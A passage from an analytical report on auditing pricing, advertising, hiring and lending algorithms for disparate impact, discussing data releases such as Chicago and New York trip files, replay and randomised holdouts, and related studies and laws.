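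People clicked on the ad at almost the same rate in both groups, about 0.5 per cent. Google has to show an ad a certain number of times before it can score the ad's quality. It had scored 95 per cent of the white-name campaigns but only 74 per cent of the Black-name ones, because people search for individual Black names less often. The scores were always low, and low-scoring ads generally stopped running, so the Black-name ads ran longer. Among names with equal search volumes, the difference between the groups was not significant.

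Suppose Google needs to show a bad ad to 100 people in a group before it can reject the ad. In a group of 300, a third will see it, but in a group of 3,000 only about 3 per cent will, so each person in the smaller group is ten times as likely to see the ad.

The result of an audit therefore depends on its date. On the first day there would presumably be no gap, because Google had not yet rejected anything. After six weeks there was a gap of 11 percentage points, and once Google had scored every campaign it might have closed again. The choice of measure matters too. Over the whole period, the average white-name campaign had 88 displays and the average Black-name campaign 13, so an auditor who counted displays would have found that the ad appeared mostly beside white names. (The six-week gap is also smaller, at 18.8 against 11.3 per cent, without the campaigns that Google never displayed.)

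When an ad is useful, an algorithm that learns quickly about a group can put that group at a disadvantage. In a second, much smaller test, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised information on employment discrimination to people who searched for "discrimination" and the name of a religious group. Within a day, Google had marked the ads for Jewish and Muslim searches as low quality, after 18 and 20 displays respectively. The people who searched for help most often therefore lost the ad first, while ads for several faiths that hardly anyone searched for remained eligible.

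### Airbnb's pricing tool

Sometimes the algorithm's effect changes because more people start using it. Airbnb introduced a tool that sets nightly prices for hosts who switch it on. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (Zhang, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) found that before the tool was introduced, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts, after accounting for differences between hosts, properties and locations. Among hosts who adopted the tool, this gap shrank by 71.3 per cent. But fewer Black hosts adopted it, and the gap among all hosts grew. Tech Brew (2021) put the increase at 20 per cent between July 2015 and August 2017.

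An auditor could accurately report either the gap among adopters or the gap among all hosts. The first shows what the tool does for hosts who use it, while the second also reflects how well Airbnb got hosts to use it. The second is the natural choice for a disparate-impact claim about how Airbnb introduced the tool.

However, lower adoption may not explain the whole increase. The Rotman School of Management, where one of the researchers teaches, reports that adopting the tool brought Black hosts an extra $13.92 a night and white hosts $5.22, and that Black hosts were 41 per cent less likely to adopt it. If half of white hosts adopted the tool, about 29.5 per cent of Black hosts would have done so. Averaged over adopters and non-adopters, the gain would then be $4.11 a night for Black hosts and $2.61 for white hosts, which would narrow the gap by $1.50. These figures alone therefore can't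 explain why the gap widened. The difference in adoption may have been larger before the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, or hosts without the tool may have lost bookings to adopters who cut their prices. The gap may also have been growing already.

### Surge prices and drivers

The choice of valuation system probably had little effect on how home prices rose and fell in Cook County. Ride-hailing fares, however, change the market they respond to, and researchers now have a fair amount of evidence about how.

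Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018), in *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, used an outage that hid the surge-price map from some Uber drivers in ten cities. They compared these drivers with those who could still see the map and found that seeing it drew drivers towards areas with higher prices and explained between 10 and 60 per cent of their decisions about where to position themselves.

*Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, an independent study by Chen, Mislove and Wilson, found that surge prices sharply reduced local passenger demand but did little to bring in more cars, according to Salon's *Uber and Lyft price-gouge customers trying to flee Seattle shooting*. The researchers created 43 accounts and requested cars over four weeks in San Francisco and Manhattan. According to ProPublica's *Uber Surge Pricing May Not Lead to a Surge in Drivers*, many drivers left surge areas because they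 expected fewer passengers there. Uber replied that its own data showed the opposite.

The two findings can both be true. A high price may attract drivers who see it on a map, while the loss of passengers drives others away. *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) estimates that a surge price increase affects drivers' movements more when it is in their current neighbourhood than when it is in a nearby one. Passengers also respond to drivers. Li and colleagues' study of Lyft's earnings guarantee found that when drivers worked more, people opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested.

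The strength of these responses matters as much to an audit as the pricing rule. Suppose a storm creates a $1.00 fare gap between Districts A and B. If enough drivers move to A to halve the gap every ten minutes, the gap averages about $0.33 over the six ten-minute periods of the next hour. If passengers give up and drivers barely respond, the same code and the same storm might produce a gap that shrinks by only a tenth each time and averages about $0.78.

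Platforms can also plan for the market's response, g. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (2026) proposes choosing the bonuses shown on drivers' maps by predicting where drivers will go as a result. A company that used such a method would have its own estimate of g and could hardly call the resulting distribution of drivers an outside circumstance.

### When to audit again

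Auditors need to track the market between audits. For home values, the assessment-to-price ratio in cheap and expensive neighbourhoods is enough to start with, and public sales records supply it. For fares, auditors can start with the number of drivers and requests in each district, along with waiting times. For advertising, they should track rival bids and how often the platform has shown each ad, and for a voluntary tool, who has adopted it.

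These records can determine when the next audit takes place. While assessments stay fixed, a rise in prices lowers the ratio by the same proportion, so

change in ln(ratio), cheap minus expensive = −[change in ln(price), cheap − change in ln(price), expensive].

In the South in 2021, prices rose by 24 per cent in the cheapest neighbourhoods and about 9 per cent in the most expensive. The ratio in the cheapest neighbourhoods therefore fell by about 12 per cent relative to the most expensive. A rule requiring a new audit after a relative change of 5 per cent would have triggered one in about five months, assuming steady growth at those rates. A law requiring annual audits would have allowed more than twice as much change between audits.

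But this rule alone would have missed the problem in 2023, when prices in the two groups grew at nearly the same rate and the new values came out too high in the neighbourhoods that had boomed. An auditor should also repeat the audit whenever the company or agency replaces its model or values, and when a trend in the model's training data ends. Liu suggests using ratios by segment as a trigger but has not tested whether this works better than a fixed schedule. It would be sensible to repeat the audit on fixed dates as well, since the indicators may miss something, and to set the trigger threshold in advance, above ordinary noise.

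Ride-hailing needs at least two audits after a major change, one immediately and another about two months later, because Uber's market has taken roughly that long to settle after fare increases.

Each audit should report the gap under current conditions and under a fixed set of reference conditions, much as a price index tracks the cost of the same basket of goods. If p⁰ gives the shares of requests under each market condition at the first audit, and f is the current price list, then

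reference gap = Σ p⁰_A(m) f_A(m) − Σ p⁰_B(m) f_B(m).

In World 1, everyone initially pays $2 a mile in a slack market and $3 in a tight one. Between March and June, more drivers come to A, and the company quietly adds $0.10 a mile to fares there.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests in tight markets, A / B | 60% / 20% | 30% / 20% |
| Extra charge in A | $0 | $0.10 |
| Gap under current conditions | $0.40 | $0.20 |
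| Gap under March conditions | $0.40 | $0.50 |

The reference gap has grown by exactly the new markup, yet the company could claim that its system has become fairer because the current gap has halved. Liu applies the same principle by comparing old and new assessments on the same sales. For search ads, the auditor could compare campaigns after the same number of displays as well as on the same date.

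If the extra drivers came to A because the company improved its dispatch rule, the reference gap leaves out their benefit because it holds conditions at their March level. Controlling for driver supply can hide the harm from a bad rule in the same way. When the two gaps diverge, the auditor still has to find out why conditions changed.

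## What legally required data releases can show

Much of the information outsiders would use to track a market is available only because a law requires someone to publish or share it. Chicago and New York City release records of ride-hailing trips, New York employers post statistics about their hiring software, platforms in the EU keep archives of advertisements, and US lenders report mortgage applications. Any of these releases can reveal an outcome gap, but few contain enough information about market conditions to separate the part of the gap due to targeting from the rest.

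### Chicago's public trip file

The City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Providers* lists 21 columns in the file for 2018 to 2022. They cover each trip's start and end times, duration, distance, pickup and drop-off areas, fare, tip and other charges, and whether the passenger agreed to share. Chicago added three columns in 2023 on whether a shared ride was matched and how much of the trip took place inside the city. The current file, the City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Providers* (2025), starts in January 2025.

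The file doesn't identify the passenger or the driver, and it omits the prices people turned down and the number of drivers nearby. In the formula Y = f(X, M), it contains the fare Y and part of the request X, but nothing about the market M. It also omits the company's name. Pandey and Caliskan put Uber's share of the Chicago market at roughly 72 per cent and Lyft's at 27 per cent, so an average fare mixes at least two pricing rules. If one company were cheaper everywhere and more popular in white neighbourhoods, the file would show a racial gap that neither company's prices contained.

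The city rounds fares to the nearest $2.50. A recorded fare of $10 could be anything from $8.75 to $11.25, or 12.5 per cent either way, and a $0.50 markup on a $10 trip would leave the record unchanged. Averages suffer much less. If fares are spread smoothly, the rounding error on a single trip is equally likely to fall anywhere between −$1.25 and $1.25, with a standard deviation of

2.50 / √12 ≈ $0.72.

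Over n independent trips, the typical error in the average is $0.72/√n, which is about 7 cents for 100 trips and less than 1 cent for 10,000. But the errors do not cancel if fares cluster. Suppose a standard trip costs $8.60 in one district and $8.80 in another. These fares will appear in the file as $7.50 and $10.00, so a $0.20 difference becomes $2.50, however many trips there are.

Trip times are rounded to the nearest 15 minutes, so two trips with the same recorded start could have begun almost 15 minutes apart, long enough for a surge to start and end. This prevents an auditor from matching trips that took place under the same market conditions, but it hardly affects a comparison of whole days or months.

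A missing variable does more damage than rounding. In World 3, District A pays a markup of $0.10 a mile, a tight market adds $1.00 a mile, and A's requests arrive in tight markets 30 percentage points more often than B's. An auditor who has no data on driver supply will estimate

0.10 + 1.00 × 0.30 = $0.40.

If prices in each district have a standard deviation of $0.60, then 1,000 trips from each give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the outcome gap of about $0.35 to $0.45. A million trips from each narrow it to between $0.398 and $0.402. The larger sample makes the estimate much more precise, but no closer to the $0.10 markup. Dang and colleagues counted around 467 million records in Chicago's files by early 2025, and none of them includes driver supply.

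The file works well for natural experiments because of the same arithmetic. Suppose the company raises A's markup from $0.10 to $0.25 while driver supply stays the same. The gap grows from $0.40 to $0.55, and subtracting the old gap from the new one removes the unknown $0.30 and leaves the $0.15 change in markup. Leccese used the file this way to study Chicago's 2020 ride-hailing tax and could detect an average price rise of little more than $0.50, although the city rounds every fare to the nearest $2.50.

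### Privacy and rare trips

The city has good reasons for making the data coarser. Schneider (2015), in *40% of NYC Taxi Trips are Uniquely Identified*, found that the pickup tract, drop-off tract and hour were enough to single out two in five New York taxi trips. Somebody who knew when a neighbour took a taxi from home could often look up where the neighbour went.

Chicago masks rare ride-hailing trips. When two or fewer trips connect the same pair of census tracts within 15 minutes, the city releases only the community areas where they began and ended (Mucci and Erhardt, 2022, *Ride-Hailing Data Suppression and Exclusion Strategies Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*). In weekday records from November 2018 to February 2020, 20.21 per cent of trips were within the city and masked. In the south and west, which tend to have lower incomes, more than half of trips were masked.

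Most researchers who use the data discard these trips. Pandey and Caliskan dropped every record with missing data, so they probably lost the largest share of trips in the neighbourhoods that mattered most to their audit. Mucci and Erhardt found that discarding masked trips and trips that cross the city boundary makes the average trip look shorter and cheaper than it is. Short trips cost more per mile, so dropping these records could have inflated the audit's estimates of fares per mile in poorer areas.

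Masking may also hide the tract of cheap trips more often than that of expensive ones. On a little-used route, a trip keeps its tract only if at least two other people make the same journey at about the same time, which is more likely when demand is high. Suppose trips from both A and B cost $2 a mile at quiet times and $3 at busy times, and a fifth of trips are at busy times, so the true average is $2.20 a mile in both. B has so much traffic that the city masks almost nothing there. In A, 10 per cent of quiet trips and 40 per cent of busy ones keep their tract. Half of the unmasked trips from A are then busy ones, and their average is $2.50 a mile, so trips from A wrongly appear to cost about $0.30 a mile more than trips from B.

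An auditor can avoid both problems by using community areas for every trip. But there are only 77, so this merges neighbourhoods whose residents may differ a good deal.

### What companies give the city

The companies already give the city much more data than it publishes. Under the City of Chicago's *TNP Reporting Manual* (2020), each company submits five files a month, on trips, drivers, sessions, vehicles and compensation. The trip file must include the fare to the cent, pickup and drop-off coordinates to four decimal places, the driver's licence number and pay, and the time the driver reached the pickup point.

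Companies must submit three other files only when the city asks for them, and two of these would help an auditor greatly. One lists every request, including those that led to no trip. According to the City of Chicago's *Trip Request* specification, it must record whether the passenger cancelled, the driver cancelled or no driver accepted. It also contains the price quoted for the company's most popular private service, so luxury cars would not distort the comparison. The other file gives the position of every logged-in driver at 60-second intervals, according to the City of Chicago.

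An official could match licence numbers and times across these files to work out roughly how many drivers were free near each request. That would be enough to estimate targeting, but not the effect of the company's dispatch rule.

### People who decided not to ride

A file of completed trips leaves out the people whom high prices affected most. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts open the app. In district A, 60 are quoted $10 and 40 are quoted $20. In district B, 80 are quoted $10 and 20 are quoted $20. Everyone quoted $10 accepts. The table shows what the file records when different shares of those quoted $20 in A decline, with the share in B fixed at half.

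| Share of A's $20 quotes rejected | Average quote, A / B | Average recorded fare, A / B | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $14 / $12 | $12.50 / $11.11 | $1.39 |
| Three-quarters | $14 / $12 | $11.43 / $11.11 | $0.32 |
| All | $14 / $12 | $10.00 / $11.11 | −$1.11 |

The true gap in quotes is $2 in every row. As the price drives away more people in A, the recorded gap shrinks, and in the last row A looks like the cheaper district.

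Even researchers who are not studying discrimination have to work around this omission. *On-Trip Matching and Pricing for Shared Rides* (2026) uses completed trips to estimate how many people in Chicago wanted a ride. The request file would help only in part, because it includes people whom no driver would accept but leaves out those who see a price and close the app without requesting a ride.

An auditor who knows only how many people are missing can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. In the first row of the table, 20 of A's 100 users and 10 of B's do not ride. If all quotes lie between $10 and $20, then

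- A's average quote is between 0.8 × $12.50 + 0.2 × $10 = $12 and 0.8 × $12.50 + 0.2 × $20 = $14
- B's average quote is between 0.9 × $11.11 + 0.1 × $10 = $11 and 0.9 × $11.11 + 0.1 × $20 = $12.

The gap is therefore between zero and $3. If the auditor also assumes that people who left had seen quotes at least as high, on average, as those who rode, the gap is between $0.50 and $2.89. That range is wide, but under that assumption A faces higher prices. The company would need to disclose only how many people opened the app, which reveals nothing about any individual.

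### New York's trip records

New York City removed different information. The *Data Dictionary* (2025) from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (NYC TLC) lists the fields for Uber and Lyft trips.

| | Chicago, public file | New York, public file |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | To the nearest $2.50 | Exact |
| Time | Start and end, to 15 minutes | Request, pickup and drop-off |
| Place | Census tract or community area | Taxi zone |
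| Company | No | Yes |
| Driver's pay | No | Yes |
| Unfilled requests and rejected quotes | No | No |
| Idle drivers | No | No |

New York gives more detail about time and money but less about place. NYC TLC's *TLC Trip Records User Guide* (2019) describes the zones, numbered 1 to 263, as approximating neighbourhoods.

The request time matters most to an auditor because the wait from request to pickup is a rough measure of driver scarcity. The company label is useful for natural experiments. If Uber changes its pricing rule and Lyft does not, Lyft's trips in the same zones can serve as a comparison, as long as few drivers and passengers switch between the two. The file also lists the congestion charge that began on January 5, 2025 as a separate item, so an auditor can subtract it from the price.

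Neither city records a passenger's race or sex, but New York's file shows whether the passenger asked for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. An auditor could compare these passengers' waits with those of others in the same zone and hour. The difference would be close to an outcome gap by disability, though unfulfilled requests would again be missing.

Recent events in New York show why an auditor should not treat driver supply as independent of the companies' decisions. The city's minimum-pay formula divides the rate for a trip by the utilisation rate, which is the share of drivers' logged-in time spent carrying passengers. NYC TLC's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) gives an example in which drivers are logged in for 2 million hours and carry passengers for 1 million. The utilisation rate is 50 per cent, so a trip with a rate of $20 before the division pays $40. If the companies locked drivers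 out of the app for 250,000 of the idle hours, utilisation would rise to 57 per cent and the same trip would pay $35.

The commission found that the companies had been restricting access for drivers who were already working a shift. It changed the formula and now requires more data on driver availability. The public trip file would show such a lockout only indirectly, perhaps as longer waits, which an auditor might blame on a shortage of drivers.

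A city can publish some information about ridehail supply without exposing passengers. According to *Toronto and Chicago Ridehail Charts*, Toronto releases a row for each active vehicle in each hour, with its time on the app, but groups trips by ward or municipality.

### Impact ratios for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish statistics rather than records. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) explains that an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the results are public. The main statistic is the impact ratio, the same selection-rate ratio that the four-fifths rule uses. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

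For tools that score applicants, the audit uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median. This rate can hide a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. The employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, of whom 17 are White and 3 are Black. The selection rates are 17 and 3 per cent, a ratio of 0.18.

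One advantage of the ratio over the trip files is that it measures an outcome gap for a named tool. But according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law does not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it. If recruiters overrule the software, audits of different scope can produce different ratios, and only an audit of the tool alone would isolate the practice a plaintiff might challenge. An auditor may also exclude particular periods of historical data if the report discloses the exclusion.

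For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in these audits. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and most companies considered their tools exempt because the law covers only software that replaces or "substantially" assists human judgment. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to stop using a tool that fails the four-fifths rule. An employer that expects an embarrassing result therefore has a strong incentive to decide that its tool is exempt, so the published ratios are probably better than those of hiring tools in general. Enforcement has done little to correct this. In December 2025 the state comptroller called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*,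 2026).

### Public archives of advertisements

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to keep a searchable public archive of the ads they show. Each entry must include the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, the main criteria the advertiser used to choose or exclude an audience, and how many people it reached. Meta's archive also breaks down each ad's EU audience by age and gender.

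These figures count people, which makes them more informative than the impressions in Meta's US settlement. The audience criteria also let an auditor collect job ads whose advertisers set no limit on gender, which rules out the advertiser's choice of audience as the direct cause of a skew. If 70 per cent of the people who saw such an ad from a delivery company were men, the remaining explanations include the platform's predictions, rival bids and the number of men and women online that week.

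Comparing two such ads from the same week and country comes close to a paired-ad test. However, the two employers may have chosen different budgets or objectives, and the archive does not have to disclose either. It also lacks the eligible audience, the baseline for measuring any skew that all job ads share. The archives are probably best for finding large gaps among thousands of real ads. An auditor can then investigate those gaps with matched ads or through the act's separate provisions for researchers.

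### Mortgage applications and credit scores

US mortgage data, which lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, go further than the other releases by including applicants' race, ethnicity and sex and by covering refused applications as well as approved ones. They still omit people who never applied because they expected a refusal. The public file also gives income, the loan amount and the census tract. To protect privacy, regulators remove credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which assess the risk of a loan.

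Those omissions greatly affect the measured disparity. In Boston in 1990, lenders refused 28 per cent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 per cent of white ones. Munnell and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, obtained credit histories and other details from the lenders and found that these explained more than half of the 18-percentage-point gap, leaving about 8 points.

The news organisation The Markup reported in 2021, using public data, that lenders were 80 per cent more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar white ones. If lenders refused 5 per cent of white applicants, they would refuse 9 per cent of similar Black applicants, a gap of 4 percentage points. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022) used the confidential version of the data to account for credit scores and other risks. They found gaps of 1 to 2 percentage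 points, and evidence that unrecorded risks explained some of the remaining gap.

The smaller figure corrects the larger one if the question is whether a lender treats equally risky applicants differently. A disparate-impact claim may instead concern the lender's reliance on the credit score. In that case the score is a mediator, and the auditor should not hold it fixed. The score may also be less reliable for some groups. Liu cites work in which Blattner and Nelson trace disparities in credit scores to noisier data on minority and low-income borrowers.

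Measuring the effect of that reliance requires another score for comparison, which newer models can provide. Until a federal regulator approved these models in 2022, Liu notes, mortgage lenders had to use ones from the early 2000s. The public file contains neither the old scores nor the new ones, but an auditor who had both for the same applicants could estimate how a switch would change the gap in refusals. Liu makes a similar comparison between old and new assessments on the same house sales.

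### When the law requires an audit

Most of these releases arrive continuously or at regular intervals, but audits are usually due on a fixed date or after a change to the software. An annual audit can rest on old data. If an employer in New York commissions an audit in January 2026 using data from all of 2025, it may rely on the results until January 2027, when the oldest records will be two years old.

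Colorado's 2024 act combined the two approaches. It would have required an impact assessment when a company first used a system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on May 14, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. As Liu explains, the new law drops the assessments and relies on notices, explanations of adverse outcomes and human review. Explaining a refusal to one applicant does not show whether the system refuses one group more often than another.

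The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check that a system complies with the act, only after a substantial modification. Its post-market monitoring rules also require providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its life. This requirement comes closest to tracking the market, but the act does not specify what finding should trigger a review. Court settlements also vary in when they require checks. SafeRent must have any new screening score validated before using it, while Meta had to report on its housing ads every four months.

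Liu points out that none of these rules requires an audit when the market moves. A rule based on modifications would have required no audit in Cook County's southern and western suburbs while the price slope drifted between 2017 and 2020.

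## Data access that would let an auditor attribute harm

Published records contain little information about the state of the market when an algorithm set a price or chose a viewer. To attribute harm, that is, to show with evidence how much of it the algorithm caused, an auditor has to ask the company for more. The auditor might ask for a few extra columns of data or for a say in which rule the company runs next month, and could answer different questions with each.

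### Five kinds of access

A decision log records each output with the inputs, model version and market conditions at that moment. Replay means running a saved copy of the model on inputs the auditor chooses. A randomised holdout is a share of cases that the company randomly assigns to a simpler or older rule and keeps for comparison. The table compares these with outcomes alone and with query access, in which the auditor sends requests to the live system. The last column refers to the three hypothetical companies that all average $2.60 a mile in District A and $2.20 in District B. The difference is due to scarcity in World 1, a markup in World 2 and both in World 3.

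| Access | What it identifies | What the auditor must still assume | Separates the three worlds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | The outcome gap | The records are complete and the trips comparable | No |
| Query access | Targeting by account | Paired requests met the same market and did not alter it | Only with data on driver supply |
| Decision logs | Targeting and the conditions part, under conditions that occurred | The log is complete, includes everything that affects the price, and covers both districts under similar conditions | Yes |
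| Replay | Targeting under any chosen conditions | The copy and its inputs match what the company used | Yes |
| Randomised holdout | The replacement effect, measured against the holdout's rule | Areas do not affect one another, and the trial lasts long enough | Depends on the rule |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least query access, because it lets them definitively attribute a response to the system that gave it. That is true of a résumé screen, but fares quoted in areas A and B in the same second may differ because A has fewer drivers. To attribute the difference to the pricing rule, the auditor must also control market conditions, which requires replay.

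A log can be useful without containing personal records. In World 3, the company could report the share of requests and the average price in each district when drivers were plentiful and when they were scarce. Those eight numbers are enough to calculate the $0.10 due to targeting and the $0.30 due to conditions. But the auditor would have to check how the company defined "scarce". If the category covers everything from three free drivers nearby to none, and A usually has fewer drivers within that range, the averages will show a markup that does not exist.

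### What replay leaves out

To measure targeting by replay, the auditor gives the pricing rule the same trip, driver supply and demand in both districts. In World 3, A's price is $0.10 higher whether the market is slack or tight. The auditor can also test the rule under conditions that have never occurred and so appear in no log.

The auditor's copy of the model must be the version that priced the disputed trips. The auditor can check this by replaying a random sample of logged requests and confirming that the prices match the logged ones to the cent. If the model has learned since then, the current copy will fail this test. Chien and colleagues suggest that researchers develop ways to reconstruct earlier versions from code fragments and deployment logs. Companies could make this reconstruction unnecessary by keeping the old versions.

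Replay also lets a regulator compare lenders before any customer pays, by running every lender's pricing rule on the same list of hypothetical borrowers. The list can include race even if the lenders never collect it, and the regulator can keep the list secret so that nobody designs a rule to pass. But the makeup of the list affects the result. Suppose a rule adds half a percentage point of interest for credit scores below 680. If 60 per cent of Black borrowers and 20 per cent of white borrowers on the list have such scores, the rule creates a gap of 0.2 percentage points between the two groups' average rates. If the shares are 30 and 25 per cent, the same rule creates a gap of 0.025 points.

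For fares, the list must fix the market conditions as well as the riders, so replay misses feedback. If the auditor removes the $0.10 markup in World 3 and replays the same requests, the gap falls from $0.40 to $0.30. In the real market, the gap would fall by only $0.05 because demand in A would rise.

The auditor can also replay the dispatch rule to see where it would have sent each driver, but this doesn't show whether the driver would have gone. A company might offer a simulation of the whole market to fill this gap, but the auditor would then depend on the company's assumptions about how drivers and passengers behave. The auditor should at least check whether the simulation correctly predicts the results of a past rule change.

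### Randomising areas and periods

A holdout captures the market's actual response, but only if the company randomises the right unit. Technology companies often randomise individual users. Suppose the company in World 3 removes the markup for a random half of A's riders. Those riders make more requests, and because both halves draw on the same drivers, the share of tight requests rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent for everyone. Riders without the markup pay an average of $2.525 and the rest pay $2.625. The $0.10 difference is twice the effect of removing the markup for everybody.

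The company should instead assign whole areas to one rule or the other for a set period, and then assign them again. Everyone in an area then faces the market that its rule helped create. Drivers still cross borders, and those who moved under one rule may stay put for a while under the next. The auditor can leave out trips near the borders and in the first hours after each switch. Switching the whole city at once removes the border problem, but each period then provides only one observation.

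The alternative rule determines which cause the holdout can detect. The table shows how far the gap would fall under two alternatives.

| Rule in the holdout | World 1, drivers avoid A anyway | World 1, dispatch draws drivers away | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's price list everywhere | $0 | $0 | $0.40 | $0.05 |
| Drivers sent in proportion to people opening the app | $0 | $0.35 | $0 | Depends on why A is tight |

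A dispatch holdout directly distinguishes the two versions of World 1, which no amount of logging or replay of the pricing rule would do. If a plaintiff has to name a particular practice, the company should assign the pricing rule and the dispatch rule by separate coin tosses, so that some areas get the new version of one and the old version of the other. This would avoid the problem with Lyft's rollout, which combined two changes.

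### How many quotes a holdout needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a $0.10 change in the gap between two groups, and prices have a standard deviation of $1. The quotes fall into four cells, one for each group under each rule, and the estimate is

(A − B under the present rule) − (A − B under the holdout rule).

With n independent quotes in each cell, the variance of this estimate is 4 × $1² / n. To detect the change with 80 per cent probability in a 5 per cent test, it must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so

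n = 4 × (2.8 × 1 / 0.10)² = 3,136 quotes per cell, or 12,544 in all.

But quotes from the same area and period share the same traffic, weather and drivers. If they come in clusters of 50 and the intraclass correlation is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the variation in prices lies between clusters, the auditor has to multiply the sample by

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8.

That makes about 33,900 quotes per cell, or 678 clusters of 50. Collecting more quotes in each cluster hardly helps. With 500 per cluster, the auditor would still need 632 clusters per cell.

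The number of clusters determines how long the trial takes. Suppose the city has 20 areas, ten for each group, and half of each ten are under the holdout rule at any time. Each period then adds five clusters to each cell, so the trial takes 136 periods. That is four and a half months if the areas switch daily. Switching weekly would give drivers more time to adjust, but the trial would take more than two and a half years. Comparing each area with itself under the two rules would shorten the trial by removing lasting differences between areas.

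An auditor should not use a replay's predicted effect to choose the size of a trial. If replay predicts a $0.10 change but feedback reduces it to $0.05, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the predicted change has only about a 29 per cent chance of detecting the smaller one. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take four times as many clusters.

### Two studies from inside Uber

Uber has given some economists records that outsiders never see. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, used data on more than a million American drivers to explain why men earned roughly 7 per cent more than women. They attribute the whole gap to three factors. According to Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, these are men's greater experience on the platform, where they choose to drive and how fast they drive. (This is Jonathan D.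 Hall of the University of Alabama. The Jonathan Hall who worked at Uber is a co-author of both studies described here.)

This account of an outcome gap is about as complete as an auditor could hope for, and it required data on each driver's sex, history, location and speed. Hall concludes that the gap cannot come from explicit discrimination because the algorithm treats all drivers identically. That answers a claim of disparate treatment but does not rule out disparate impact, because experience, location and speed are mediators, and the pay formula determines how much each is worth.

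Suppose one driver covers ten miles in 20 minutes and another takes 22. If the company pays $1.00 a mile and $0.20 a minute, they earn $42.00 and $39.27 an hour, a gap of 6.5 per cent. If it pays $0.50 a mile and $0.45 a minute, the faster driver still earns $42.00 but the slower one earns $40.64, so the gap halves even though both drive exactly as before. To find out how much of the 7 per cent gap Uber could avoid, an auditor would have to specify another pay formula and allow for drivers' responses to it.

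The other study, *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016), examined nearly 50 million sessions on UberX, Uber's standard service, in its four largest American markets during the first 24 weeks of 2015. Uber calculated each surge multiplier to many decimal places but showed riders a rounded figure. A rider with a calculated multiplier of 1.249 paid 1.2 times the normal fare, while one at 1.251 paid 1.3 times. Their market conditions were almost identical, so comparing them is a regression discontinuity at the threshold where the price was rounded.

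Expected waiting times also changed at the thresholds, which might have affected riders' decisions. Cohen and colleagues could adjust for this because Uber also rounded waiting times to whole minutes, which created a second set of thresholds. Most of their estimates of price elasticity were between −0.4 and −0.6. At an elasticity of −0.5, the 8 per cent increase from 1.2 to 1.3 would reduce requests by about 4 per cent.

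This comparison measures one part of the market's response, g, which is how passengers react to a higher price in the short run. The data included people who saw a price and closed the app, who are missing from every public trip file. An auditor could run the same comparison separately for Districts A and B to see whose residents a surge drives away, but it would not show whether the algorithm caused more surges in A.

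Uber's business rules sometimes set a price well below what the algorithm recommended, and the researchers could not remove all of the affected sessions from the records. An auditor who replayed the algorithm without knowing about these overrides would get the wrong price and might not know why.

### Auditing with less

Few auditors will get this kind of access. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage, to see how much the form of the data matters. The simulated auditor had aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Even for the simple task of comparing outcomes between groups, common ways of reducing or anonymising individual records could greatly increase the error.

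Sampling reduces precision most for small groups. If a company cuts a file to 1,000 people and 5 per cent of them belong to the protected group, the auditor has 50 people from whom to estimate that group's selection rate. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Accurate totals for the full population would be more useful than this sample, provided the company breaks them down by market conditions as well as by group.

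Chien and colleagues note that even when agencies and litigants compel disclosure, companies often hand over incomplete or inconsistent information, because their documentation is poor or because they are withholding data. Some records never existed. Allstate, for example, kept no information on policyholders' race, so when it settled a claim that its credit scoring overcharged minority customers, nobody could notify the people the settlement covered.

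New York's financial regulator had an easier time investigating complaints that the Apple Card's credit decisions discriminated against women. The bank could identify the factors behind each disputed decision, and the regulator's regression analysis found no disparate impact. This was possible because the records were good and because one person's credit limit has little effect on the next applicant's. Equally good fare records would still not show what caused a driver shortage.

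Limited access may be enough for some legal questions. At the third step of a case, for example, the plaintiff tries to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without building a rival to the company's model. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models and extrapolates from them to estimate the smallest disparity that a model as large as the company's could achieve at each level of accuracy. This takes test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and of how much data the company trained it on.

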